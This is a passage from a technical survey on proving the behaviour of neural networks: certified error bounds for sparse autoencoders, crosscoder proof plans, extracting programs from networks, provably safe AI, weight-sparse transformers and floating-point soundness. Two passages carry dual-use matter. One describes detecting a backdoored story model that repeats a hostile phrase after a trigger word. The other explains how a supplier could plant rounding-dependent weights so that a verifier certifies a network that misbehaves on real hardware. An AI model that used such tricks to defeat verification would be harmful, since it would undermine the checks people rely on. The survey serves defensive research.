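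The verifier starts by computing the range of each feature's input over the box. Within that range, it replaces the feature's ReLU with a straight line plus an interval that covers the error. The encoder, the lines and the decoder are now all linear, so the verifier can multiply them into a single matrix $M_{\mathrm{TC}}$, with an interval $I_{\mathrm{TC}}$ for the accumulated errors. It encloses the MLP in the same form, layer by layer. For every $H$ in the box, this gives

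$$\mathrm{MLP}(H) - \mathrm{TC}(H) \;\in\; (M_{\mathrm{MLP}} - M_{\mathrm{TC}})\,H + I_{\mathrm{MLP}} - I_{\mathrm{TC}}.$$

Subtracting the matrices first makes the bound much tighter, because variation that both outputs share can cancel. For example, if the MLP were $2H$ and the transcoder $1.9H$, only $0.1H$ and the two errors would remain. Shared variation also cancels when a verifier compares a circuit with its network.

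Collapsing the transcoder into one matrix also reduces the computation for that part of the network by a factor of about 32. GPT-2's transcoders have 24,576 features, but the collapsed matrix is only 768 by 768, so the verifier never has to track a set in the larger space.

The smallest valid $\delta$ is too hard to compute exactly, so the researchers bound it from both sides. An attack searches the box for the largest error it can find, which gives a lower bound. For the upper bound, the researchers try to verify a value of $\delta$, halve it after a success or double it after a failure, and then narrow the search toward the smallest value the verifier can prove. If the attack finds an error of 3, and the verifier can prove 8 but not 6, the smallest valid $\delta$ lies between 3 and 8.

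At layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified bound on the autoencoder's error is below 1 on average. Rewording a sentence changed the model's activations by similar amounts, so the bound is about as large as the changes an auditor would want to read from the features.

Both the attack's lower bound and the verifier's upper bound rise in later layers, so the trend isn't just a result of looser proofs. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacement networks in later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret. However, some of the growth may only reflect scale, because the bounds are absolute and activations in GPT-2 tend to get larger with depth. A bound relative to the size of the activations would give a fairer comparison between layers.

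The same trend appeared in the other model families, with wider brackets. One reason for the extra width can be seen in Llama 3.2's autoencoder, which has 131,072 features and keeps only the 32 largest, so the verifier has to determine which features could be among the 32 at some point in the box. This leaves 5,336 features undecided after one synonym and nearly all of them (131,037) after a full rephrasing. At layer 1, the median bracket goes from 0.055–0.225 for one synonym to 0.187–1.935 for a full rephrasing. The upper end grows much faster than the lower, so the bracket constrains the true error less for larger changes.

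### Later layers by another measure

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about later layers, at least for one model. They certify a different quantity, the model's average prediction loss on ordinary web text, with high probability over the texts sampled. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. The original model's loss can't exceed the patched model's loss plus the average change that the reconstruction causes, with one allowance added for features missing from a calibration sample and another for sampling error.

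At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences, these terms are

$$6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 \approx 7.9 \text{ bits per token}.$$

The original model's measured loss is 5.3 bits, while guessing uniformly from the vocabulary would give a loss of 17 bits. A bound counts as non-vacuous if it is below the loss from uniform guessing. No amount of additional test data would make the bounds for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 non-vacuous. With the layer-4 reconstruction in place, the model's most likely token matches the original model's only 0.8% of the time, compared with 67% for layer 30.

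The two findings are compatible, because an error in a late layer has less computation left to distort. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked how errors spread and found that Llama's early reconstruction errors grew severely within a layer or two, while the late ones barely grew. The late reconstructions also started closer to the original. In GPT-2, the choice of layer mattered much less. A large $\delta$, the worst-case error in one coordinate, may therefore do little harm to predictions on average.

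Beating uniform guessing is a lenient standard, though. Layer 20 of Llama passes even a stricter version of the test with 450,000 test sequences, although the patched model loses 8.7 bits per token and agrees with the original on the top token only 36% of the time. The bound is also an indirect way to certify the model's loss, since testing the model directly gives 5.5 bits at layer 30's sample size. The measured change in loss is more informative about the autoencoder than whether it passes the test. None of these results cover text chosen to mislead, which is Ladner and Althoff's concern.

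### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff also tried to make the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 easier to certify. They fine-tuned it on 600 sentences with an added loss term that penalized the size of the set of possible errors over each box. This verification-aware training lowered the median certified bound by about 90%. It also made the autoencoder sparser, reducing the average number of active features per input from 74 to 14. The training kept the bounds small on other layers of GPT-2 too, while ordinary adversarial training did not.

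After the 90% reduction from retraining, the median bound is still about 50, which implies an original bound of roughly 500. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound after retraining is above 870. By comparison, the box for the median test sentence extends only 0.69 from its centre. GPT-2's residual stream has a few coordinates with unusually large values, and these may account for much of the bound because $\delta$ has to cover the worst coordinate, but an auditor still couldn't treat an error of 50 as negligible.

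A further experiment shows what the retraining gains and costs. Here every sentence gets a box of the same width in all 768 coordinates, centred on its original activation vector. These are the median certified bounds:

| Distance from centre to edge of box | Original autoencoder | After verification-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

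Retraining improves the bound for the larger boxes but nearly triples it for the smallest, where the activations hardly change. The retrained autoencoder therefore seems to be less accurate on the original sentences but steadier around them. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge a small loss of accuracy and compare it to the usual trade-off in training networks to resist attacks.

### Which features provably stay

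The ranges that the verifier computes for each feature also give a guarantee about the top-20 list. A feature is certain to stay in the top $K$ if fewer than $K$ other features can reach its lowest possible value. If $s$ of the original $K$ features pass this check, the overlap index is at least

$$\underline{J} = \frac{s}{2K - s}.$$

For example, suppose $K = 2$ and feature A ranges over $[8, 10]$, B over $[5, 9]$ and C over $[4, 6]$, and that A and B are the top two features for the original sentence. Only B can reach A's minimum of 8, so A is certain to stay in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's minimum of 5, so B might drop out. At least one of the original two features is therefore certain to stay, and the overlap is at least 1/3.

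Even after retraining, an auditor who reads the labels of the top 20 features in GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder could be sure of only two or three staying in the top 20 for every vector in the box. The guaranteed overlap is therefore at most about 0.08.

Ladner and Althoff suggest that the proofs fall short because GPT-2 itself is unstable. It changes its most likely next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful autoencoder should reflect that instability. This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because the top prediction stays the same for the other 79%, while the proof fails to certify most of the features. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the method, which assumes that every competing feature can reach its highest value at once, even if no single vector in the box produces all those values. The search for harmful vectors also covers activations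 that no paraphrase produces, whereas the 21% figure comes from real paraphrases.

The 21% may include some reasonable changes of prediction. WordNet lists synonyms for each sense of a word, such as "flora" and "works" for two senses of "plant", and a swap based on the wrong sense changes the meaning. To separate these causes, one could check whether the features are steadier on paraphrases that preserve both the meaning and the prediction.

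The retrained autoencoder has about 14 active features on an average input, so a list of its top 20 usually includes some that are inactive. Losing one of those from the list wouldn't change an auditor's interpretation.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these theorems covers one layer and one word of one sentence. It holds for every vector in the box, but the researchers built the box from paraphrases they ran through the model, and they can compute the error on those directly, without a proof. The proof also covers the rest of the box, which is useful if other paraphrases fall inside it. Nothing guarantees that they do, so the theorem doesn't yet cover every way to reword the sentence.

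To prove a bound that holds when words are replaced by synonyms, one can enclose the vectors of each word's synonyms in the smallest convex region that contains them. The verifier then has to track these regions through every attention and MLP sublayer. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) showed how to do this for attention in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, by extending zonotopes to softmax and to products of activations. Their verifier, DeepT, certified regions with an average radius 28 times larger than earlier methods could. It was also the first to certify transformers against attacks that can replace every word in a long sequence with any of its synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

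That work certifies robustness only to substitutions, and it does not certify an interpretation. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that insertions, deletions and swaps of words need separate treatment. Ladner and Althoff's starting regions have the same limit because each token is assigned one region, so a free rephrasing, which may have a different number of tokens, falls outside them.

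Following the regions through a model as deep as GPT-2 makes them too large for a useful proof about faithfulness. Ladner and Althoff therefore propose chaining separate proofs, with an input box for each block. The verifier proves that the first block sends the synonym regions into the second block's box, that the second block sends its box into the third's, and so on. If every step holds and the replacement network's error is small over each box, the proofs combine into one theorem about every combination of synonyms at every layer.

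At present, a block's possible outputs don't fit inside the box, the range of inputs that the next block's proof assumes. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small, as it would be if a block's output could range from −5 to 5 in some coordinate while the next block's proof assumed a range from −1 to 1. Enlarging the box loosens the bounds proved for the second block and widens its output range, which may then no longer fit into the third block's box. Other options are to give the verifier more time to tighten the bounds on the first block's output, or to retrain that block so that its output varies less.

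Ladner and Althoff describe the current boxes as "a bit too small", but the results for uniform boxes suggest that enlarging them would make the bounds much looser. When the distance from centre to edge rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the median bound for the retrained autoencoder rises from 95 to about 18,100. The comparison is rough because the paraphrase boxes have different widths in different coordinates, but if their bounds grew at a similar rate, a chain that fits together could still certify nothing useful about the features.

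### The crosscoder plan

A chained proof would cover rewordings of a single sentence, whereas the plan Jason Gross described to Filan aims at a model's average loss over a whole dataset. The plan uses a crosscoder because it describes a text with a single list of features for all layers, so features don't have to be matched from one layer to the next.

Finding the proof requires running every text through the model and the crosscoder, and storing which features are active on each token and how strongly. This takes at least as much computation as testing the model on every text, but only the checking counts toward proof length. The checker decodes the stored features at the last layer and computes the loss the model would have if the crosscoder were exact. It also decodes them at the first layer and measures the distance to the text's real embedding. The proof must then bound how far that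 initial error, and any new errors, can grow through the network.

Doing this for each text separately would save nothing, because every text would still have to go through every layer. The plan is to send each feature through the network on its own and add up the results. Nonlinear functions make features interact, so this sum can be wrong. If one feature adds 5 to a neuron's input and another adds −3, the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$. Taken separately, the two features give $\mathrm{ReLU}(5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 5$. The proof has to bound these errors, and Gross proposed to do it for pairs of features.

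With 10,000 features, checking the pairs would cost roughly

$$10{,}000^2 = 100 \text{ million runs},$$

or about half as many if each pair needs only one check. The plan therefore pays off only for a dataset with more texts than that. With ten billion texts it would replace ten billion runs with 100 million, a hundredfold saving before the cost of decoding the stored features for each text. A crosscoder with 16 million features, as many as the autoencoder for GPT-4, would need about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ runs.

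Filan asked why considering pairs of features should be enough, when three or five might interact in some strange way. Gross answered that a proof can use groups of any size, and that larger groups give tighter bounds but require more computation. Considering features singly would give very loose bounds. If 100 features were active at once, each feature's analysis would have to treat the other 99 as errors, each as large as it could be. Using pairs makes it possible to identify the strongest feature at each neuron and count only what the others add there. Gross would use triples only where this leaves a large error.

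*Interactions between crosscoder features* carries out the MLP part of the plan on small models. Its main experiment uses a crosscoder with 1,536 features on a model that writes simple stories. This gives about 2.4 million (1,536²) pairs of features, slightly more than the 2.1 million stories in the training set. A run on one pair would be shorter than a run on a whole story, but with a dataset of this size, using pairs would save little computation even if the bounds were tight.

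One way to tighten the bounds is to raise the strongest feature's share of the total contribution at each neuron above the usual 30%. Researchers did this by penalising the contributions of all the other features when they trained the crosscoder. The share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, to 80% with a 20% increase, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off looked similar in a family of models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o could describe features trained with the penalty about as accurately as those trained without it.

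They then tested whether the strongest feature at each neuron is enough to preserve most of the model's performance. In the second of the model's four layers, they deleted everything except that feature. With a moderate penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But the stronger penalty that reached the 80% share also halved the performance of the full reconstruction in that layer, even though reconstruction error rose only modestly.

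Some networks may not allow such concentration. On a transformer trained for modular addition, reconstruction broke down once the strongest feature's share passed 60%. The researchers attribute this to each neuron's need for both a sine and a cosine component, which no single feature can provide. A proof for such a neuron would have to keep at least two features. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a version that does, though it takes more computation for each feature kept.

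The interaction measure may be useful before this work yields a proof, as Gross had hoped. The researchers applied it to a version of the story model fine-tuned to repeat a hostile phrase after a trigger word. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger and at part of the hostile phrase, even though the crosscoder's training data contained neither. This is an early result on one small model with a very conspicuous trigger.

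Several parts of the proof are still missing. In their experiments, the researchers pick the strongest feature anew for every token, so a checker that did the same would have to go back through the whole dataset. They hope to avoid this by grouping texts in which the same features dominate. For attention, they can split the scores into contributions from pairs of features, and only a few pairs mattered much in the examples they examined, but they haven't turned this into a bound. They also haven't worked out how to handle layer normalization, though they mention training models without it as one option.

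## Changing or replacing the network to make a proof possible

The proofs so far deal with networks as training left them, and many of the bounds are loose because small errors and interactions add up. Another option is to change the network to make a useful proof feasible. Ladner and Althoff did this on a small scale by retraining an autoencoder to make it easier to certify, and Gross suggested fine-tuning a model to suppress its noise. Some researchers go much further, replacing the trained network with a readable program or training a network in which almost every weight is zero.

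### From a network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction of programs from small networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the current item, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs.

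MIPS first looks for the smallest RNN that can learn the task. It trains larger and larger networks, with five random seeds for each size, until one gets every example in a test batch right. Then it searches the smaller sizes again.

MIPS next simplifies the weights. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix doesn't change the outputs if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Training therefore ends up in an arbitrary coordinate system, and the weights look random. MIPS changes to coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect one another as little as possible, then rounds every weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number. For an RNN that sums the last five inputs, this turned a program full of constants like 483 into one that passes the inputs along a queue and adds them up.

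The third step is to replace the hidden vectors with discrete states. In the RNN for binary addition, 10,000 hidden vectors fall into four tight clusters, so the hidden state holds two bits. In tasks with whole numbers, the vectors often form a regular grid. For example, if a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, these equal $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$, and MIPS can work with $k$ instead.

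At this point $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. The clusters aren't labeled with the bits they represent, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Four clusters allow 24 assignments and eight allow 40,320, but sixteen allow about 21 trillion, so this step can't scale far as it stands.

For binary addition, the core of the extracted program amounts to this, with the variables renamed:

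```
carry = 0
for i in range(10):
    total[i] = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
    carry = (carry + s[i] + t[i]) > 1
```

The symbol `^` means exclusive or. The program adds two ten-bit numbers the way people add on paper, starting from the lowest bit and carrying. The RNN learned to carry without being given the rule. To add 3 and 1, the program reads the bits 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first pair gives 0 and a carry, the second gives 0 and another carry, and the third gives 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4.

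MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had discarded every task that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate measures only extraction. The solved tasks include running sums, parity and some simple equations of motion. MIPS failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7 and on the running maximum, and it extracted addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others, such as finding the most common number so far, failed because the RNN stored a continuous quantity instead of discrete states. The networks were very small, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state.

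### Whether the proof covers the network

Michaud and colleagues translated the addition program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, ignoring any carry out of the last bit. There are only about a million such pairs, so one could also run the RNN on all of them. The program is more useful for longer numbers, where testing every pair is impossible but the same argument about carrying still works.

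This theorem is about the program $P$, and it applies to the network $N$ only if someone also proves that

$$N(x) = P(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

MIPS doesn't establish that its program matches the network, because it counts a task as solved when the program gives the right answers, whether or not the network would give the same ones. The rounding step can make the two differ. Suppose an RNN keeps a running total but multiplies it by 0.9999 at each step. For ten whole numbers below 100, the final total is off by less than 0.5, so rounding it always gives the right answer. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the first one counts for only about 90% of its value. MIPS would round 0.9999 to 1 and produce a program that is correct for lists of any length. A proof that this program is correct would be valid even though the network is wrong on long lists.

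One could prove equivalence by surrounding each cluster of hidden vectors with a region. Write $R_s$ for the region of program state $s$. A verifier would have to show that the RNN starts in the right region, that $g$ gives the program's output everywhere in each region, and that

$$\forall h \in R_s: \quad f(h, x) \in R_{\mathrm{next}(s,x)}$$

for every state $s$ and input $x$. The network and the program then agree on sequences of every length, by induction. For binary addition, there are four states and four possible pairs of input bits, so 16 small queries would cover all the transitions. This is the same kind of chaining that Ladner and Althoff proposed for the blocks of GPT-2, where the outputs of one block did not fit into the next block's box. Tight clusters make it more likely that the regions fit.

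Someone who deploys the program and discards the network doesn't need to prove that the two are equivalent. But the specification for addition is complete, and anyone who can write a complete specification for a simple task can usually write the program too. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks where nobody knows how to write the algorithm, and the specifications available for those tasks are partial, such as "never open the valve while the pump is running". One could prove such a property about the extracted program and use ordinary testing to check that it still performs the task well.

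### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their safety strategy on this idea in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful hardware to run only software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets human specifications. They expect that this software will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Networks would still do the learning, since gradient descent finds good algorithms much more easily than a search through all possible programs. They argue that conventional software can then run the learned algorithm just as efficiently, so replacing the network should not reduce performance.

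A language model could write the software directly, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI able to turn all of its own knowledge into code might have to be as generally capable as a person, and by then it may be too late. They therefore also propose having a second AI, with full access to the first one's weights, use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that safety requires proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, it can be violated somehow, and a capable enough hostile AI may find out how. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. The hardness results for verification imply that some true specifications probably have no short proof, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists. They could reply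 that we should deploy only systems that do have short proofs, but then it matters a great deal what those systems can do.

The claim that a program can replace the network with no loss of performance is the weakest part of the argument. A trained network is already a program, a long list of multiplications and additions, and copying that list into Python makes it no easier to verify. The extracted program has to be much shorter or better organised than the network. Some tasks have such a program. The Max-of-K transformer contains a lot of noise that is hard to bound, but a one-line program that returns the largest number is more accurate than the transformer. Much of a translation system's skill, however, may consist of a huge number of facts and exceptions, and there may be no short program that translates equally well. The results from MIPS don't settle whether tasks like translation have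 short programs, since people already know how to program all 62 of its tasks.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote a broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks verifiers from 0 to 10, with a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9. The accuracy bounds for Max-of-K are of this kind, with the input distribution serving as a very simple world model.

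Interpretability plays a fairly small role in this framework. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs. For instance, a language model might translate a program from C to Rust, and the verifier would prove the two programs equivalent without examining the model. Interpretability is one way to convert a network, or an important module of one, into code that a verifier can handle. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that interpretability could strengthen evidence from testing. If two redundant safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases and fail independently, both fail once in a million. Interpretability might identify parts of a single model that could serve as redundant safeguards, but it would be hard to show that parts trained together fail independently.

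Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could guarantee that certain bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

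Dickson's objection about scale concerns the size of the world model, so it would apply even if the network were easy to verify. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a finished proof, a buyer would have to confirm that it describes the machine they have.

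A reader replied under the post that the proposals require something narrower. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and a proof of that could rely on comparing each order with a list of sequences instead of simulating a body. This answers the objection for known pathogens but not for new ones. Martinez Suñe replied that the framework doesn't require a zero failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities of harm.

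Dalrymple and colleagues had themselves anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They propose to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the system provably meets its specification in the model over $n$ steps, it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

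With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. $\epsilon$ also has to come from observing the world, so the guarantee is only as good as that evidence. They add that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than "provably safe".

Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which names Dickson's post and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that building such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. This contradicts Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that replacement would involve no loss.

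A related programme, Safeguarded AI, has since changed direction. Dalrymple started it at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could deliver economic value in safety-critical work. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models improved so fast that it no longer made sense to fund specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, and the money would do more good if spent on the tools themselves. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals on a general-purpose workflow is now marked as cancelled. Ammann has taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and the programme now focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Cybersecurity suits the approach better than biology does,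 because much of what has to be modelled is software, which can be modelled exactly.

### Networks with almost no weights

One can also keep the neural network but train it to be simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models this way on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

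Having few connections per neuron should help with structureless error, where the worst-case bound on a sum of $n$ similar terms is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical value. That factor is about 45 for a neuron that reads all 2,048 channels of the residual stream, but only 2 for a neuron with four incoming weights. After a second layer of the same kind, the factors are about 2,000 and 4. This rough calculation ignores the nonlinear parts of the network.

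Gao and colleagues measured circuit size rather than bounds. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when every node outside it is fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss.

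The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. These components have only 41 connections in total, so the ones this circuit doesn't use can be inspected too.

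Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, so the same number of open brackets gives a lower estimate in a longer list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single open bracket among 20 tokens. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did, as did similarly capable dense models. Understanding the circuit therefore led to a counterexample to the claim that the model always closes nested lists correctly, without a verifier.

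The evidence for these circuits comes from ablation experiments, not proofs. Fixing every node outside the circuit at its average value preserves performance, while removing the circuit ruins it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which the outside nodes can take any of the values they have on real data. That test is close to Hadad and colleagues' patching robustness, which a verifier could in principle certify. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports, again from experiments, that many of the surviving weights have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models.

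Some parts of the models' design could make verification harder. At many points, the models keep only the largest quarter of their activations and set the rest to zero. A similar rule in Llama's autoencoder left the verifier with thousands of undecided features. The models also still use attention and normalization.

### What provability costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of the same capability, both to train and to run. Hardware accounts for part of this gap. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its dense matrix units but only about 60 trillion on its other units, and scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the dense units. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to match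 the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The tradeoff between capability and interpretability isn't fixed. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a model with more total weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. But there is no comparable figure for provability. The 16-fold reduction is in circuit size, and a circuit 16 times smaller might tighten the bound a lot or hardly at all. One could test this directly by training a sparse and a dense model to the same loss, giving a verifier the same specification and time limit for both, and comparing the bounds.

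Researchers could avoid most of the computation needed to run a sparse model by using it only to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with linear maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other quotation mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. As with an extracted program, a theorem about the sparse model would apply to the dense one only with a proved bound on the difference between them. That bound would have to account for all the dense model's weights.

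The capability lost through extraction depends almost entirely on the task. MIPS either produces a program that is as accurate as the network and takes less computation to run, or it produces nothing that can be deployed. Requiring a proof probably also sacrifices no capability in the uses that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with, such as software that provably refuses access without valid credentials, because conventional code already does these jobs. The loss is likely to be greatest for general-purpose language models, which do many things that nobody knows how to program.

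## Rounding errors, proof checkers and AI-written proofs

A proof about a network describes a mathematical function, but people rely on a computer running that network. Most of the proofs described so far use exact real numbers, while computers round almost every result. The proofs also depend on software that may have bugs, such as the program that computes the bound. Someone who calls a network verified may have checked for only some of these possible errors.

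### Why the order of a sum matters

Networks often run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring values are 8 apart, so a computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. The sum of three numbers can then depend on the order of addition:

$$(10^8 + 1) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 1 = 1.$$

With real numbers, both results are 1. In practice the order isn't always fixed, because graphics processors split long sums into parts that are computed at the same time. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order can vary with scheduling, and that software libraries choose between different implementations of the same operation.

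Some verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding the lower limit of each interval down and the upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the real-number result. But the deployed machine may add in a different order, and its output can then fall outside the interval. For example, if the verifier uses the second order above, every step is exact and its interval is $[1, 1]$, but a deployed machine that uses the first order outputs 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the real-number output, and practically sound if it bounds the output of the network as deployed. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

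An attacker could exploit this. Suppose a supplier adds $1000(1 - s)$ to the output of a harmless network, where $s$ is the three-number sum. With real numbers, the extra term is always zero, so a proof that the output stays small is correct. On hardware that computes $s = 0$, the output increases by 1,000. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found efficient ways to produce cases that show two verifiers are unsound.

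Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these, and for most networks the rounding errors are small. Whatever the order, the error in a sum of $n$ numbers is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|, \qquad u = 2^{-24}.$$

For 768 numbers of size 1, this allowance is about 0.035. For the three-number sum it is about 24, so a verifier that included it would not have certified the tampered network. But the allowances loosen every bound and build up over layers like other structureless error. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to achieve computationally. Work on it continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). For now, rounding matters most when a network passes its specification by a very small margin, or when whoever supplied the weights had a reason to cheat.

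### Rounding in the Max-of-K proofs

Gross and colleagues discuss rounding in an appendix. Their general argument $Q$ is about real numbers, but the program $C$ that computes the bound uses floating-point arithmetic, and so does the model. Suppose $C$ returns $b$, that rounding changes its result by less than $\varepsilon$, and that the model's accuracy in floating point differs from its real-number accuracy by less than $\varepsilon'$. Then the model as it actually runs has an accuracy of at least

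$$b - \varepsilon - \varepsilon'.$$

They expect that existing methods can supply both numbers, but leave this to future work. Strictly speaking, the cubic proof's certified accuracy of 0.953 still lacks these two corrections.

The corrections are probably tiny. $C$ counts a case as correct when the right answer has the highest logit, and its lead is usually several units. Requiring a lead of at least 0.01 would probably cover the rounding in such a small model and would hardly change the count. Brute force needs no such correction if it uses the same arithmetic as the deployed model, because it measures the accuracy directly.

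### What proof assistants have checked

A proof assistant is a program for writing theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core, called the kernel, checks every step, so people have to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem. Lean is one of the most widely used proof assistants. Checking a bound on a network involves checking the general argument that the method is sound, the program that carries out the method, and the run of that program on particular weights.

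| | General argument | Program | Run on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | On paper | PyTorch | Ordinary floating point |
| Ladner and Althoff | Partly in Lean | MATLAB | Ordinary MATLAB run |
| George and colleagues | Core interval rules in Lean | Lean | Lean's fast floating point, which the kernel can't inspect |

Ladner and Althoff computed bounds on sparse autoencoders and transcoders by adding steps to an existing verifier called CORA, such as collapsing the transcoder into a single matrix. They used Lean to check that each added step can only enlarge the set of possible outputs. They assumed that CORA itself is sound, which is a real gap because verifiers in the annual competition sometimes give wrong answers. Lean also didn't check the run that produced the bounds for GPT-2. Rounding is a minor concern here because the median bound is about 50 even after retraining.

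TorchLean, a library for defining, training and verifying networks inside Lean, covers more of the process. George and colleagues point out that a verifier usually checks an exported copy of a network, and exporting can change the network. If the copy pads images differently at the edges, for example, the certificate applies only to the copy and not to the network people run. TorchLean uses the same definition to run the network and to prove things about it.

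TorchLean's theorems are about general methods. One shows that backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients for training, gives the correct derivative for any network built from operations whose own derivative rules are correct. Others show that the core rules for propagating intervals are sound. The library also defines 32-bit arithmetic exactly and proves that the basic operations round correctly as long as nothing overflows. But it doesn't prove that a particular graphics processor follows this definition, so fast code that runs on these processors has to be tested or trusted.

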